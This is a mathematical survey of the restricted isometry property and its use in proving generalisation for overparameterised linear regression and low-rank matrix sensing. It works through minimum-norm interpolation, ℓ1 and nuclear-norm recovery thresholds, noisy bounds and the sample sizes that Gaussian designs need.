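# Restricted isometry and generalisation in overparameterised regression and matrix sensing

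## Linear measurements, overparameterised models and test error

A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. Such a model can usually fit its training data exactly in infinitely many ways, many of which predict badly on new data. The restricted isometry property is one of the main tools for proving that a particular fit predicts well. A set of measurements has this property if it nearly preserves the size of every simple signal. The property comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that emerged around 2004 and reconstructs signals from far fewer measurements than unknowns.

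Machine-learning theorists took an interest because neural networks pose a similar puzzle. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, cite a 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which deep networks reached zero training error even on randomly labelled data. Similar networks often predict well when trained on real labels, so their ability to fit the training data cannot explain why they predict well. Linear regression and matrix sensing show the same behaviour and are simple enough for exact proofs. However, the correspondence with neural networks that Hastie and colleagues describe holds only when training barely changes the network's weights.

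### One problem in two forms

In linear regression each training example pairs an input xᵢ, a list of d numbers, with a label yᵢ. The standard model assumes that a fixed, unknown vector w* produced the labels:

yᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, w*⟩ + noise, for i = 1, …, n.

Here ⟨xᵢ, w*⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries of xᵢ and w*. If the inputs are the rows of an n × d matrix X, called the design matrix, then noiseless data satisfy y = Xw*. When n is at least d and the columns of X are linearly independent, these equations have a single solution, so solving them recovers w*. The interesting case is when n is smaller than d.

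Matrix sensing replaces the unknown vector with an unknown d × d matrix M*. Each of the n measurements is the inner product of M* with a known measurement matrix, yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M*⟩, which is again a sum of entry-by-entry products. Writing the entries of each matrix as one long list turns this into linear regression with d² unknowns. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) treat the measurement matrices as training inputs and the measurements as labels, and the learner seeks the linear rule that connects them. Matrix completion, where each measurement reveals one entry of M*, is a special case. *Implicit Bias via Spectral Neural Networks and Non-linear Matrix Sensing* (2024) notes that multi-task learning, where the columns of the matrix are the predictors for separate tasks, is another.

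With fewer equations than unknowns, recovery is possible only if the true vector or matrix has some simple structure. For vectors, the usual assumption is sparsity, meaning that only k of the d entries of w* are nonzero. For matrices, it is low rank, meaning that M* is a sum of r matrices, each a column times a row. Describing a d × d matrix of rank r takes r(2d − r) numbers. For d = 100 and r = 2, that is 396 numbers, compared with 10,000 entries in the full matrix.

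In *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007) worked out how closely the two assumptions match. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions, and its rank is the number of non-zero singular values. A diagonal matrix has as many non-zero singular values as non-zero diagonal entries, so sparse recovery is the diagonal case of low-rank recovery. The norms match too. The last column of the table uses the vector (3, −4, 0) and the matrix with those numbers on its diagonal as examples.

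| Norm | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm of a vector, ‖w‖₁ | Sum of the absolute values of the entries | 7 |
| ℓ2 norm of a vector, ‖w‖ | Square root of the sum of squared entries (ordinary length) | 5 |
| Nuclear norm of a matrix | Sum of the singular values | 7 |
| Frobenius norm of a matrix, ‖M‖_F | Square root of the sum of squared entries, or equally of squared singular values | 5 |
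| Spectral norm of a matrix | Largest singular value | 4 |

The ℓ1 norm of a vector with k non-zero entries is at most √k times its ℓ2 norm, and the nuclear norm of a rank-r matrix is at most √r times its Frobenius norm. For example, a vector with ℓ2 norm 1 has ℓ1 norm 1 if it has a single non-zero entry, but about 31.6 if it is spread evenly over 1,000 entries. A small ℓ1 norm relative to the ℓ2 norm is therefore associated with sparsity, and a small nuclear norm relative to the Frobenius norm with low rank. Algorithms can minimise either norm efficiently, whereas finding the sparsest or lowest-rank solution is computationally hard in general.

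### What a perfect fit leaves open

The training loss of a candidate w is its average squared error on the training examples, (1/n) Σ (⟨xᵢ, w⟩ − yᵢ)². The test error is its expected squared error on a fresh input from the same distribution, measured here against the noiseless label. A model generalises when its test error is low.

Gradient descent is the basic training method. It starts from some first guess w₀, the initialisation, and repeats the update

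wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss and η the step size. Each update moves the parameters in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. When the loss has a single minimum, the starting point affects only how long the search takes. An overparameterised model has a continuum of minima, and the starting point helps to determine which of them the search ends at.

An overparameterised linear model can have zero training loss and still have large test error. The null space of X is the set of vectors v with Xv = 0, and its dimension is at least d − n. For any v in it, X(w* + v) = Xw*, so w* + v fits noiseless data as well as w* does. Scaling up a nonzero v keeps the fit perfect but moves the estimate arbitrarily far from w*. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, note that exact fitting determines the estimate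 only up to the null space and that the choice within it can change generalisation dramatically. The same holds in matrix sensing, where Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023), in *Implicit Balancing and Regularization*, observe that an overparameterised loss may have infinitely many global minimisers with arbitrarily large test error.

*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) applies the signal-processing idea of aliasing to overparameterised models. Suppose the true function is the constant 1, measured at n evenly spaced points 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. A cosine that completes n cycles over the unit interval also equals 1 at each of those points, though it falls to −1 between them. Engineers call the two functions aliases. Adding any multiple of their difference to the constant leaves every measurement unchanged. More features mean more aliases, and the n measurements don't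 distinguish the constant from any of them.

### When prediction and recovery coincide

Statisticians distinguish predicting well from finding the true parameters. For one important class of inputs the two are the same task. An isotropic Gaussian input has independent entries, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Let ŵ be the estimate and h = ŵ − w* its error. On a fresh input x, independent of the training data, the prediction misses the noiseless label by ⟨x, h⟩. Squaring, taking the expectation and writing xⱼ for the entries of x gives

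E⟨x, h⟩² = Σⱼ Σₗ hⱼ hₗ E[xⱼxₗ] = Σⱼ hⱼ² = ‖ŵ − w*‖².

The middle step works because E[xⱼxₗ] is 1 when j = l and 0 otherwise. So the test error equals the squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, use this identity but score predictions against noisy fresh labels, which adds the noise variance to the right-hand side regardless of the estimate. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023) has the matrix version, where the test error under Gaussian measurement matrices is the squared Frobenius distance ‖M − M*‖_F² plus the noise variance.

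The derivation holds for any input distribution with mean zero, uncorrelated entries and unit variances, not only the Gaussian. Alexander and colleagues measure generalisation in matrix sensing without an input distribution. They average the squared error over an orthonormal basis of the space orthogonal to the training measurements. If a matrix M fits the data exactly, the error M − M* lies entirely in that space. The average is then ‖M − M*‖_F² divided by d² − n, provided the n measurement matrices are linearly independent. Generalisation error therefore again increases with recovery error.

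For non-isotropic inputs, the test error generally differs from the squared parameter error. If the entries of x have covariance matrix Σ, the same expansion gives a test error of (ŵ − w*)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w*), which weights each direction of the parameter error by how much the inputs vary along it. Suppose the features are uncorrelated. An error of 10 in the coefficient of a feature with variance 0.01 adds only 1 to the test error, the same as an error of 0.1 for a feature with variance 100. If some combination of features never varies, a model can have the wrong coefficients and still predict perfectly. A recovery theorem for isotropic designs is therefore also a theorem about prediction, but for correlated or badly scaled features, studying prediction requires the weighted error.

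On noiseless data, the training loss of ŵ is ‖Xh‖²/n, the average of ⟨xᵢ, h⟩² over the n training inputs. If h were fixed before the data were drawn, this average would have expectation ‖h‖² and, for large n, would lie close to it. But h depends on the training inputs through ŵ, so training can drive h into the null space of X, where the average is zero however large ‖h‖² is.

### A perfect fit that misses most of the signal

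The simplest way to choose among perfect fits is to take the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive an explicit formula for it from the singular value decomposition of X. Gradient descent started at w₀ = 0 also finds this solution, without an explicit penalty on the norm. The gradient of the training loss is always a linear combination of the rows of X, so the iterates stay in the row space, the set of all such combinations. Hastie and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to a least-squares solution if the step size is small enough, and the row space contains only one such solution. Every other perfect fit is this solution plus a nonzero null-space vector. Null-space vectors are perpendicular to the row space, so by Pythagoras adding one increases the norm.

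How well does this solution predict when the data are noiseless and the inputs isotropic Gaussian? Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the row space. The minimum-norm solution is then exactly Pw*, the part of the truth that lies in the row space, and its error is the part left over in the null space. By Pythagoras again,

‖ŵ − w*‖² = ‖w*‖² − ‖Pw*‖².

It remains to find the average size of Pw*. The Gaussian distribution looks the same after any rotation, so the row space is a uniformly random n-dimensional subspace and the direction of w* makes no difference to the average. One may therefore point w* along each of the d coordinate axes in turn and average the results. For unit vectors the d squared projections add up to the trace of P, which is n, so each captures n/d on average. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the geometric reading: a random n-dimensional subspace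 of a d-dimensional space captures, on average, the fraction n/d of any fixed vector's squared length. Hence

E‖ŵ − w*‖² = (1 − n/d) ‖w*‖².

With d = 1,000 and n = 200, 80% of the squared norm remains as error. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%. Belkin and colleagues show that the error concentrates around its mean, so most draws of the inputs give a similar error. In this example the standard deviation is about 1.8 percentage points. Reducing the error to 10% would take 900 measurements.

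The formula does not depend on the sparsity of w*. Suppose w* has one entry equal to 1 and 999 zeros. The minimum-norm solution gives the true feature a coefficient of about 0.2 and the other 999 features small coefficients, typically around 0.013 in size. Of the total error of 0.8, the shrunken coefficient accounts for 0.64 and the other coefficients for 0.16. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* calls this effect bleeding and plots it for n = 5,000, d = 30,000 and a truth confined to the first 500 features, where much of the signal is spread over the other 29,500. As the number of features grows, the test error approaches that of predicting zero.

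Matrix sensing behaves the same way if gradient descent starts from zero and adjusts the entries of M directly. The expected error is then (1 − n/d²) ‖M*‖_F². For the rank-2 matrix with d = 100, 2,000 Gaussian measurements would again leave 80% of the squared norm unrecovered, although 396 numbers describe the matrix completely.

Kur and Pathak note that the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm generalises well when there is no noise and the truth is sparse enough. Both solutions have zero training loss on the same examples, so the difference comes entirely from which solution the method selects, not the data.

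However, selection does not help if the design cannot distinguish between sparse vectors. If two columns of X are identical, moving a vector's only non-zero entry from one of those positions to the other leaves the labels unchanged, so no algorithm can tell which vector produced them. More generally, two k-sparse vectors differ in at most 2k entries, so the design must not map any such non-zero difference to zero, or close to zero if recovery is to be robust to noise. The restricted isometry property rules this out for all sparse vectors at once, including those that depend on the training data.

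A guarantee for an overparameterised model therefore needs both a property of the design and a reason why training ends at a simple solution. Explicitly minimising the ℓ1 or nuclear norm provides that reason by construction. Gradient descent does not minimise either norm explicitly, and in the example above it ends at a solution that is far from sparse. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) proved that, under restricted isometry, gradient descent reaches a solution close to the true low-rank matrix when it starts close to zero and trains a factor U, with M = UUᵀ, instead of M itself.

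## The restricted isometry property and what it proves (2005 to 2014)

Candes and Tao introduced the restricted isometry property in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2004, journal version 2005) to solve a problem about error-correcting codes. A sender encodes a message f as a longer vector Af, and the channel corrupts a few entries, so the receiver gets Af + e with e sparse. Multiplying by a matrix F with FA = 0 removes the message and leaves Fe. If the receiver can find e from Fe, they can subtract it to get Af and then recover f. Decoding is therefore sparse regression with F as the design matrix.

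### The definition for sparse vectors

The restricted isometry constant of order k, written δₖ, is the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Xv‖²/n ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖² for every k-sparse v.

Dividing by n gives the columns of a design with unit-variance entries a length of about 1, the scale Candes and Tao used. A design has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order k when δₖ is suitably small, and how small depends on the theorem. The constant never decreases as the order increases, because a higher order covers more vectors. At order 1, it measures only how far the squared column lengths are from 1.

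The RIP can also be stated in terms of submatrices. Let X_S contain any k columns of X, and let c hold the corresponding entries of a vector v that is zero elsewhere. Then ‖Xv‖²/n = cᵀG_S c, where the Gram matrix G_S = X_SᵀX_S/n contains the inner products between the chosen columns, divided by n. Over unit vectors c, cᵀG_S c ranges from the smallest eigenvalue of G_S to the largest. The RIP of order k with constant δ therefore means that the Gram matrix of every k-column submatrix has all its eigenvalues between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. For example, if two columns scaled by 1/√n have unit length and inner product 0.3, their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 0.7 and 1.3. Two identical columns give an eigenvalue of 0, so δ₂ is at least 1.

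A design with n < d cannot nearly preserve the length of every vector, but the RIP only requires the vectors in its null space to be dense. Candes and Tao pointed out that a linear dependency among many columns, unlike one among a few, is not an obvious obstacle to sparse recovery.

A small example shows that the two requirements are compatible. Suppose d = 100 and the measurements record each entry of v minus the mean of all its entries, which gives 99 independent measurements. The all-ones vector is mapped to zero. In general, subtracting the mean reduces the squared length by (Σvᵢ)²/100. For a 5-sparse vector, (Σvᵢ)² is at most 5‖v‖², so at least 95% of the squared length remains and δ₅ = 0.05.

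### The definition for low-rank matrices

For matrix sensing, the sensing operator 𝒜 collects the n measurements into one vector,

𝒜(M) = (⟨A₁, M⟩, …, ⟨Aₙ, M⟩)/√n.

Its restricted isometry constant of order r, δᵣ, is the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖M‖_F² ≤ ‖𝒜(M)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖M‖_F² for every M of rank at most r.

On diagonal matrices this reduces to the definition for sparse vectors. Recht and colleagues, who introduced the low-rank version, did not square the norms, so their constants need converting. An unsquared constant of 0.1 lets the length vary between 0.9 and 1.1 times its true value. The squared length then varies between 0.81 and 1.21 times its true value, which gives a constant of up to 0.21 in the notation used here.

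They also noted that the k-sparse vectors form a finite collection of flat subspaces, one for each choice of k positions, whereas the matrices of rank at most r form a continuous curved set. So the sparse case has a finite (if enormous) list of submatrices to consider, and the low-rank case has no such list. The basic proofs still carry over to low-rank matrices, because they rely on little more than the fact that the difference of two rank-r matrices has rank at most 2r.

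### Uniqueness

If δ₂ₖ < 1, noiseless data are consistent with only one k-sparse vector. Suppose w and w′ are both k-sparse and Xw = Xw′. Their difference h = w − w′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so

0 = ‖Xh‖²/n ≥ (1 − δ₂ₖ)‖h‖².

Since 1 − δ₂ₖ is positive, h must be zero. The matrix proof is the same with 𝒜 in place of X and rank in place of sparsity.

The converse holds after rescaling. Suppose X sends no non-zero 2k-sparse vector to zero, and let α and β be the smallest and largest values of ‖Xv‖²/n over 2k-sparse unit vectors, so that α > 0. Dividing the squared lengths by (α + β)/2 gives a restricted isometry constant of (β − α)/(β + α), which is below 1. Vandermeulen (2026), in *The Silhouette Operator*, states the same equivalence for matrices and uses it as the model for the new problem of identifying a two-dimensional probability distribution from a few one-dimensional projections.

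Uniqueness does not provide a practical way to find the solution. The obvious method is to try every set of k columns, but there are about 8 trillion such sets when d = 1,000 and k = 5. Efficient recovery requires a smaller RIP constant, and the proof uses one more fact about the RIP.

### Inner products

A design that nearly preserves lengths also nearly preserves angles. If u and v are both k-sparse, then

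|⟨Xu, Xv⟩/n − ⟨u, v⟩| ≤ δ₂ₖ ‖u‖ ‖v‖.

To prove this, scale u and v to length 1 and write the inner product in terms of lengths:

⟨Xu, Xv⟩/n = (‖X(u + v)‖² − ‖X(u − v)‖²)/(4n).

Both u + v and u − v are 2k-sparse. The RIP therefore bounds the right-hand side from above by

¼[(1 + δ₂ₖ)‖u + v‖² − (1 − δ₂ₖ)‖u − v‖²] = ⟨u, v⟩ + δ₂ₖ,

where the last step uses ‖u + v‖² + ‖u − v‖² = 4. Swapping the signs of δ₂ₖ gives the lower bound. Candes and Tao proved the case in which u and v have no non-zero position in common. Then ⟨u, v⟩ = 0, and the lemma implies that the measurements of the two vectors are nearly perpendicular.

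### The null space property and exact recovery

ℓ1 minimisation picks, among all w with Xw = y, the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Whether it recovers every k-sparse vector from noiseless data depends only on the null space of X. For a set S of positions, let h_S be the vector that keeps the entries of h in S and sets the rest to zero, and let Sᶜ be the remaining positions. X has the null space property of order k if

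‖h_S‖₁ < ‖h_Sᶜ‖₁

for every non-zero h in its null space and every set S of k positions. In words, no null-space vector has half or more of its ℓ1 norm on k entries.

The property guarantees recovery. Let S contain the non-zero positions of w*, and let w* + h be any other perfect fit. By the triangle inequality,

‖w* + h‖₁ = ‖w* + h_S‖₁ + ‖h_Sᶜ‖₁ ≥ ‖w*‖₁ − ‖h_S‖₁ + ‖h_Sᶜ‖₁ > ‖w*‖₁.

So every other perfect fit has a larger ℓ1 norm than the true vector. Conversely, if some h and S violate the property, let w* = h_S. The vector −h_Sᶜ has the same measurements as w*, because Xh = 0, and its ℓ1 norm is no larger, so w* is not the unique minimiser.

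Bandeira and colleagues give a short proof that δ₂ₖ < 1/3 implies the null space property. Take a non-zero h with Xh = 0 and sort its entries by size. Let S₀ hold the positions of the k largest, S₁ the next k, and so on. Because Xh = 0, the vector Xh_S₀ equals minus the sum of the other Xh_Sⱼ. Write δ for δ₂ₖ. The RIP and then the inner-product lemma give

(1 − δ)‖h_S₀‖² ≤ ‖Xh_S₀‖²/n = −Σⱼ≥₁ ⟨Xh_S₀, Xh_Sⱼ⟩/n ≤ δ ‖h_S₀‖ Σⱼ≥₁ ‖h_Sⱼ‖.

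Dividing by ‖h_S₀‖ leaves a bound on the largest block in terms of the smaller ones. The sorting now helps. No entry in a block exceeds the average size of the entries in the block before it, so ‖h_Sⱼ‖ is at most 1/√k times the ℓ1 norm of the preceding block. Adding these up over all j gives at most ‖h‖₁/√k. Finally ‖h_S₀‖₁ ≤ √k ‖h_S₀‖, and the factors of √k cancel:

‖h_S₀‖₁ ≤ (δ/(1 − δ)) ‖h‖₁.

For δ < 1/3 the fraction is below 1/2, so the k largest entries, and therefore any k entries, account for less than half of the ℓ1 norm. This is the null space property, which guarantees that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse vector exactly.

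Candes and Tao proved their original theorem differently, using linear-programming duality, and its condition holds whenever δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ < 1. Unlike their earlier results on random measurements, the theorem is deterministic and guarantees that a single design with small enough constants works for all k-sparse vectors.

Recht and colleagues proved the matrix counterpart, in which nuclear-norm minimisation recovers every matrix of rank r if the unsquared constant of order 5r is below 1/10, which holds whenever the squared constant is below 0.19. The proof needs an extra step because a matrix has no fixed positions on which to split the error. They wrote the error as H₀ + H꜀, where H₀ has rank at most 2r and the row and column spaces of H꜀ are perpendicular to those of M*. The nuclear norms of M* and H꜀ therefore add, so the nuclear norm of H꜀ cannot exceed that of H₀ if the estimate's nuclear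 norm is no larger than that of M*. They then split H꜀ into blocks of 3r singular values. The condition is of order 5r because H₀ and one block together have rank at most 2r + 3r.

### How large the constant may be

Over the following years several groups raised the threshold at order 2k. Candès showed that δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 suffices, and *A Note on Guaranteed Sparse Recovery via ℓ1-Minimization* lists the subsequent improvements to 0.453 and, when k is large or a multiple of 4, to 0.472. Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, ended the search. They proved that for any t ≥ 4/3 the condition

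δₜₖ < √((t − 1)/t)

guarantees exact recovery by ℓ1 minimisation, and that no larger threshold does so for all k. The same thresholds hold for nuclear-norm minimisation, with r in place of k.

| Order of the constant | Sharp threshold |
|---|---|
| k | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| 4k/3 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 2k | 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 |
| 3k | √(2/3) ≈ 0.816 |
| 4k | √3/2 ≈ 0.866 |

The threshold at order k comes from earlier work that Cai and Zhang cite. For orders tk with t below 4/3, Cai and Zhang conjectured a threshold of t/(4 − t), which matches the table at orders k and 4k/3. Zhang and Li later settled the conjecture, according to *Truncated Sparse Approximation Property and Truncated q-Norm Minimization* (2018). The restricted isometry constant grows with the order, so a higher threshold in the table is not necessarily easier to meet. For Gaussian designs, Cai and Zhang estimated that order 2k is close to the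 best choice.

Their proof replaces the sorted blocks with a geometric fact. If every entry of a vector is at most α in size and its ℓ1 norm is at most sα, then the vector is a weighted average of s-sparse vectors whose entries are also at most α in size. For example, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) is the average of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). This turns the dense tail of a null-space vector into an average of sparse vectors, to which the RIP applies directly. The block argument, by contrast, loses accuracy each time it bounds one block by the one before.

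Davies and Gribonval (2009), in *Restricted Isometry Constants where ℓp sparse recovery can fail for 0 < p ≤ 1*, had already shown that the threshold at order 2k cannot exceed 1/√2. They constructed matrices with δ₂ₖ arbitrarily close to 1/√2 for which ℓ1 minimisation fails on some k-sparse vector. Their matrices have a one-dimensional null space, as do those Cai and Zhang built for other orders.

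An example of Cai and Zhang's construction with k = 5 and d = 20 uses a vector z with five entries equal to 1, twelve equal to 1 − √2 (about −0.414) and three zeros. The design removes the component along z and preserves everything perpendicular to it. The 10-sparse vectors that lose the most are proportional to z restricted to its ten largest entries in absolute value, and they keep 17% of their squared length. 10-sparse vectors perpendicular to z keep all of it. The smallest δ₁₀ that rescaling the design can achieve is 0.709, just above 1/√2.

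Let w* have ones in the first five positions and zeros elsewhere, so its ℓ1 norm is 5. The vector w* − z has the same measurements but a smaller ℓ1 norm of 4.97, from twelve non-zero entries of 0.414. So ℓ1 minimisation returns w* − z, which misses all five true features. Its squared error is 7.06, compared with 5 for the all-zero vector.

Recovery can still succeed when the constant is above the threshold. Davies and Gribonval also built matrices with δ₂ₖ arbitrarily close to 1 for which ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse vector. A shorter companion paper, *The Restricted Isometry Property and ℓp sparse recovery failure*, attributes the pessimism of RIP guarantees to taking the worst case over coefficients, signs, supports and all matrices with a given constant at once. Another reason is that the RIP depends on how the measurements are combined. Multiplying X on the left by an invertible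 matrix leaves the null space unchanged, so it does not affect whether noiseless ℓ1 minimisation succeeds, but it can change δ₂ₖ a great deal.

### Recovery from noisy labels

With noise, the scale of the measurements does matter, because a little noise causes a large error in any direction that the design shrinks nearly to zero. Davies and Gribonval therefore expected the RIP to remain important.

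Let τ be the root-mean-square size of the noise on the labels. Consider the w with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those whose root-mean-square residual is at most τ. Cai and Zhang proved that if w* is k-sparse and δ = δ₂ₖ is below 1/√2, then

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ 2τ √(2(1 + δ)) / (1 − √2 δ).

For δ = 0.2 the error is at most 4.3τ, and the bound grows without limit as δ approaches 1/√2. The bound extends to w* that is only approximately sparse, with an added term proportional to the ℓ1 norm of its entries outside the k largest, divided by √k. At δ = 0.2 the coefficient of this term is about 3.4.

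This bound allows for the worst possible noise, so it does not improve with more data. Independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² is far more benign, because it mostly points in directions that no sparse vector could explain. The Dantzig selector takes advantage of this. It also minimises the ℓ1 norm, but instead of limiting the size of the residual it limits the residual's correlation with each column of X. In the present notation, Cai and Zhang's bound for it is

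‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ (64/(1 − √2 δ)²) · σ² k log d / n,

with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. The constant is large, about 124 for δ = 0.2, but the error now falls in proportion to 1/n.

Could another method do much better? Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls*, answered this for every possible method, including ones too slow to run. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve over all k-sparse w*. They showed that its square is of order

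σ² k log(d/k) / n.

The lower bound requires that the design not stretch 2k-sparse vectors too much, and the matching upper bound also requires that it not shrink them too much. The RIP of order 2k guarantees both conditions. The upper bound comes from least squares over all k-sparse vectors, which requires an exhaustive search. Raskutti and colleagues concluded that ℓ1 methods reach the same rate up to constant factors but need somewhat stronger conditions on the design.

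If the k relevant features were known, ordinary least squares on those features would have a squared error of about σ²k/n. The minimax rate is larger by a factor of log(d/k) because the method also has to find them. With σ = 1, n = 200, k = 5 and d = 1,000, the error with known features is about 0.025, and the minimax formula gives 0.13 before constants. Raising d to a million increases the latter only to 0.31. Irrelevant features harm the accuracy of a method that looks for sparse solutions far less than that of the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit.

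### Training loss and test error over all simple models

For isotropic inputs, where the test error equals the squared recovery error, these theorems are also statements about generalisation. If both w and w* are k-sparse, their difference is 2k-sparse. Applied to that difference on noiseless data, the RIP of order 2k becomes

(1 − δ) × test error ≤ training loss ≤ (1 + δ) × test error.

The inequality holds for every k-sparse w at once, so it holds even for one chosen by training on the data. Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee uniform convergence. Such guarantees usually bound the difference between training loss and test error, but the RIP bounds their ratio, so a k-sparse model with zero training loss also has zero test error.

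In matrix sensing the argument takes one line. Let M and M* both have rank at most r, let ε be the mean squared training loss of M on noiseless measurements, and let δ be the constant of order 2r. Then

‖M − M*‖_F² ≤ ‖𝒜(M − M*)‖²/(1 − δ) = ε/(1 − δ).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, the squared error is at most 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125. The other half of the RIP shows that it is at least 0.01/1.2 ≈ 0.0083, so the training loss determines the test error to within a factor of 1.5. Cai and Zhang use the vector form of this inequality as a step in one of their proofs. The inequality holds regardless of how training found M or whether the loss is convex.

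Noise weakens the bound but does not break it. If the labels carry noise of root-mean-square size τ, the triangle inequality gives ‖𝒜(M − M*)‖ ≤ √ε + τ, and hence

‖M − M*‖_F ≤ (√ε + τ)/√(1 − δ).

With τ = 0.1 and the same ε and δ, the squared error is at most 0.05.

The bound also extends to models that are only approximately low rank. Suppose the fitted matrix is L + E, where L has rank r and E is a small remainder of any rank. Splitting E into rank-one pieces and applying the RIP to each shows that ‖𝒜(E)‖ is at most √(1 + δ) times the nuclear norm of E. If that nuclear norm is 0.01, the bound on the squared error in the noiseless example rises from 0.0125 to about 0.018. This extension matters because gradient descent rarely produces a matrix of exactly low rank.

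But the order of the RIP has to match the rank of the error. If the search allows rank R, then M − M* can have rank R + r, and the bound needs the RIP constant of order R + r. A model that allows full rank, R = d, needs the constant of order d, which covers every d × d matrix. With fewer than d² measurements, some non-zero matrix has all its measurements equal to zero, so that constant is at least 1 and ε/(1 − δ) gives no bound.

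The mean-subtraction example has a matrix version. Let d = 100 and let 9,999 measurements record everything about M except its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The squared length lost is (trace of M)²/100. The absolute value of the trace is at most the nuclear norm, which for a rank-4 matrix is at most twice the Frobenius norm, so the loss is at most 4% of the squared length and δ₄ ≤ 0.04. If the true matrix M* has rank 2, it is therefore the only rank-2 matrix that fits the data perfectly.

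Yet M* + cI, where I is the identity matrix, fits the same data perfectly for every number c. Its squared error, 100c², can be arbitrarily large. Its rank is at least 98 when c is not zero, so the RIP of order 4 does not bound its error.

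## Gaussian designs and the sample size they need

Random designs save far more measurements than the examples so far, which discard only a mean or a trace and so save just one. The standard case is an n × d matrix X whose entries are drawn independently from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008), in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*, showed that such a design has the RIP with high probability once n reaches a constant times k log(d/k), where the constant depends on δ. Their proof starts with a single vector, extends the result to all vectors with the same non-zero positions, and then covers every choice of positions.

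### One vector

If a unit vector v is fixed before the design is drawn, each ⟨xᵢ, v⟩ is a standard normal variable. Then ‖Xv‖² is a sum of n independent squared standard normals, which is a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom. It follows that ‖Xv‖²/n has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/n). With n = 200, the scaled design typically changes the squared length of a given vector by about 10%.

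Much larger changes are very unlikely. For a standard normal g and any θ < 1/2, the expectation of exp(θg²) is (1 − 2θ)^(−1/2). Applying Markov's inequality to exp(θ‖Xv‖²) and choosing the best θ, which is ε/(2(1 + ε)), gives

P(‖Xv‖²/n ≥ 1 + ε) ≤ exp(−(n/2)(ε − log(1 + ε))).

The corresponding bound for shrinking by ε is smaller still. Since ε − log(1 + ε) is at least ε²/2 − ε³/3, both cases together satisfy

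P(|‖Xv‖²/n − 1| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−n c(ε)), with c(ε) = ε²/4 − ε³/6.

Baraniuk and colleagues use this inequality. Its leading term, ε²/4, gives the factor 1/δ² in the sample size, so halving the allowed distortion takes about four times as many measurements for the same probability of failure.

The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so for a finite list of N vectors, n of order log N/ε² would be enough. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a classical result on compressing point clouds, rests on this argument. As Bandeira and colleagues point out, the lemma covers a known, finite number of vectors of any kind, whereas the RIP covers infinitely many vectors, but only sparse ones.

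### All vectors on one support

The support of a vector is the set of positions of its non-zero entries. For a set S of k positions, a net is a finite set of unit vectors supported on S such that every unit vector supported on S is within distance δ/4 of a vector in the net.

Adding points at least δ/4 apart until no more fit produces a net of at most (12/δ)^k points. Balls of radius δ/8 around the points do not overlap, and all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + δ/8. Comparing volumes in k dimensions gives at most (1 + 8/δ)^k points, which is below (12/δ)^k.

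Now apply the inequality for one vector, with ε = δ/2, to every point of the net. To extend the result to the vectors between the points, let 1 + A be the largest value of ‖Xv‖/√n over all unit vectors supported on S. If q is the net point nearest to v, then v − q is also supported on S and has length at most δ/4. Therefore

‖Xv‖/√n ≤ ‖Xq‖/√n + ‖X(v − q)‖/√n ≤ 1 + δ/2 + (1 + A)δ/4.

Taking the largest value on the left gives A ≤ δ/2 + (1 + A)δ/4. The coefficient of A on the right is small, so solving for A gives A ≤ δ. The same decomposition shows that ‖Xv‖/√n is at least 1 − δ. These bounds are on lengths, and squared lengths can differ from 1 by up to 3δ, so running the argument with δ/3 in place of δ gives the RIP in the form used here.

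### All supports

There are at most (ed/k)^k ways to choose k positions out of d. By the union bound, the probability that the argument fails on any of them is at most

2 exp(k log(ed/k) + k log(12/δ) − n c(δ/2)).

This is small once n exceeds a constant times k(log(ed/k) + log(1/δ))/δ². The log(1/δ) appears because the net becomes finer as δ shrinks. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) removes it by working with the Gram matrix G_S. For any symmetric matrix B, the largest value of |vᵀBv| over unit vectors is at most twice its largest value over a net with spacing 1/4. Applying this to B = G_S − I takes only 9^k points however small δ is. The failure probability becomes at most

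2 exp(k log(ed/k) + k log 9 − n c(δ/2)),

and so, for some constant C,

n ≥ C k log(ed/k)/δ²

is enough. The factor k log(ed/k) is the logarithm of the number of supports. The directions within each support add only k log 9, which the constant absorbs.

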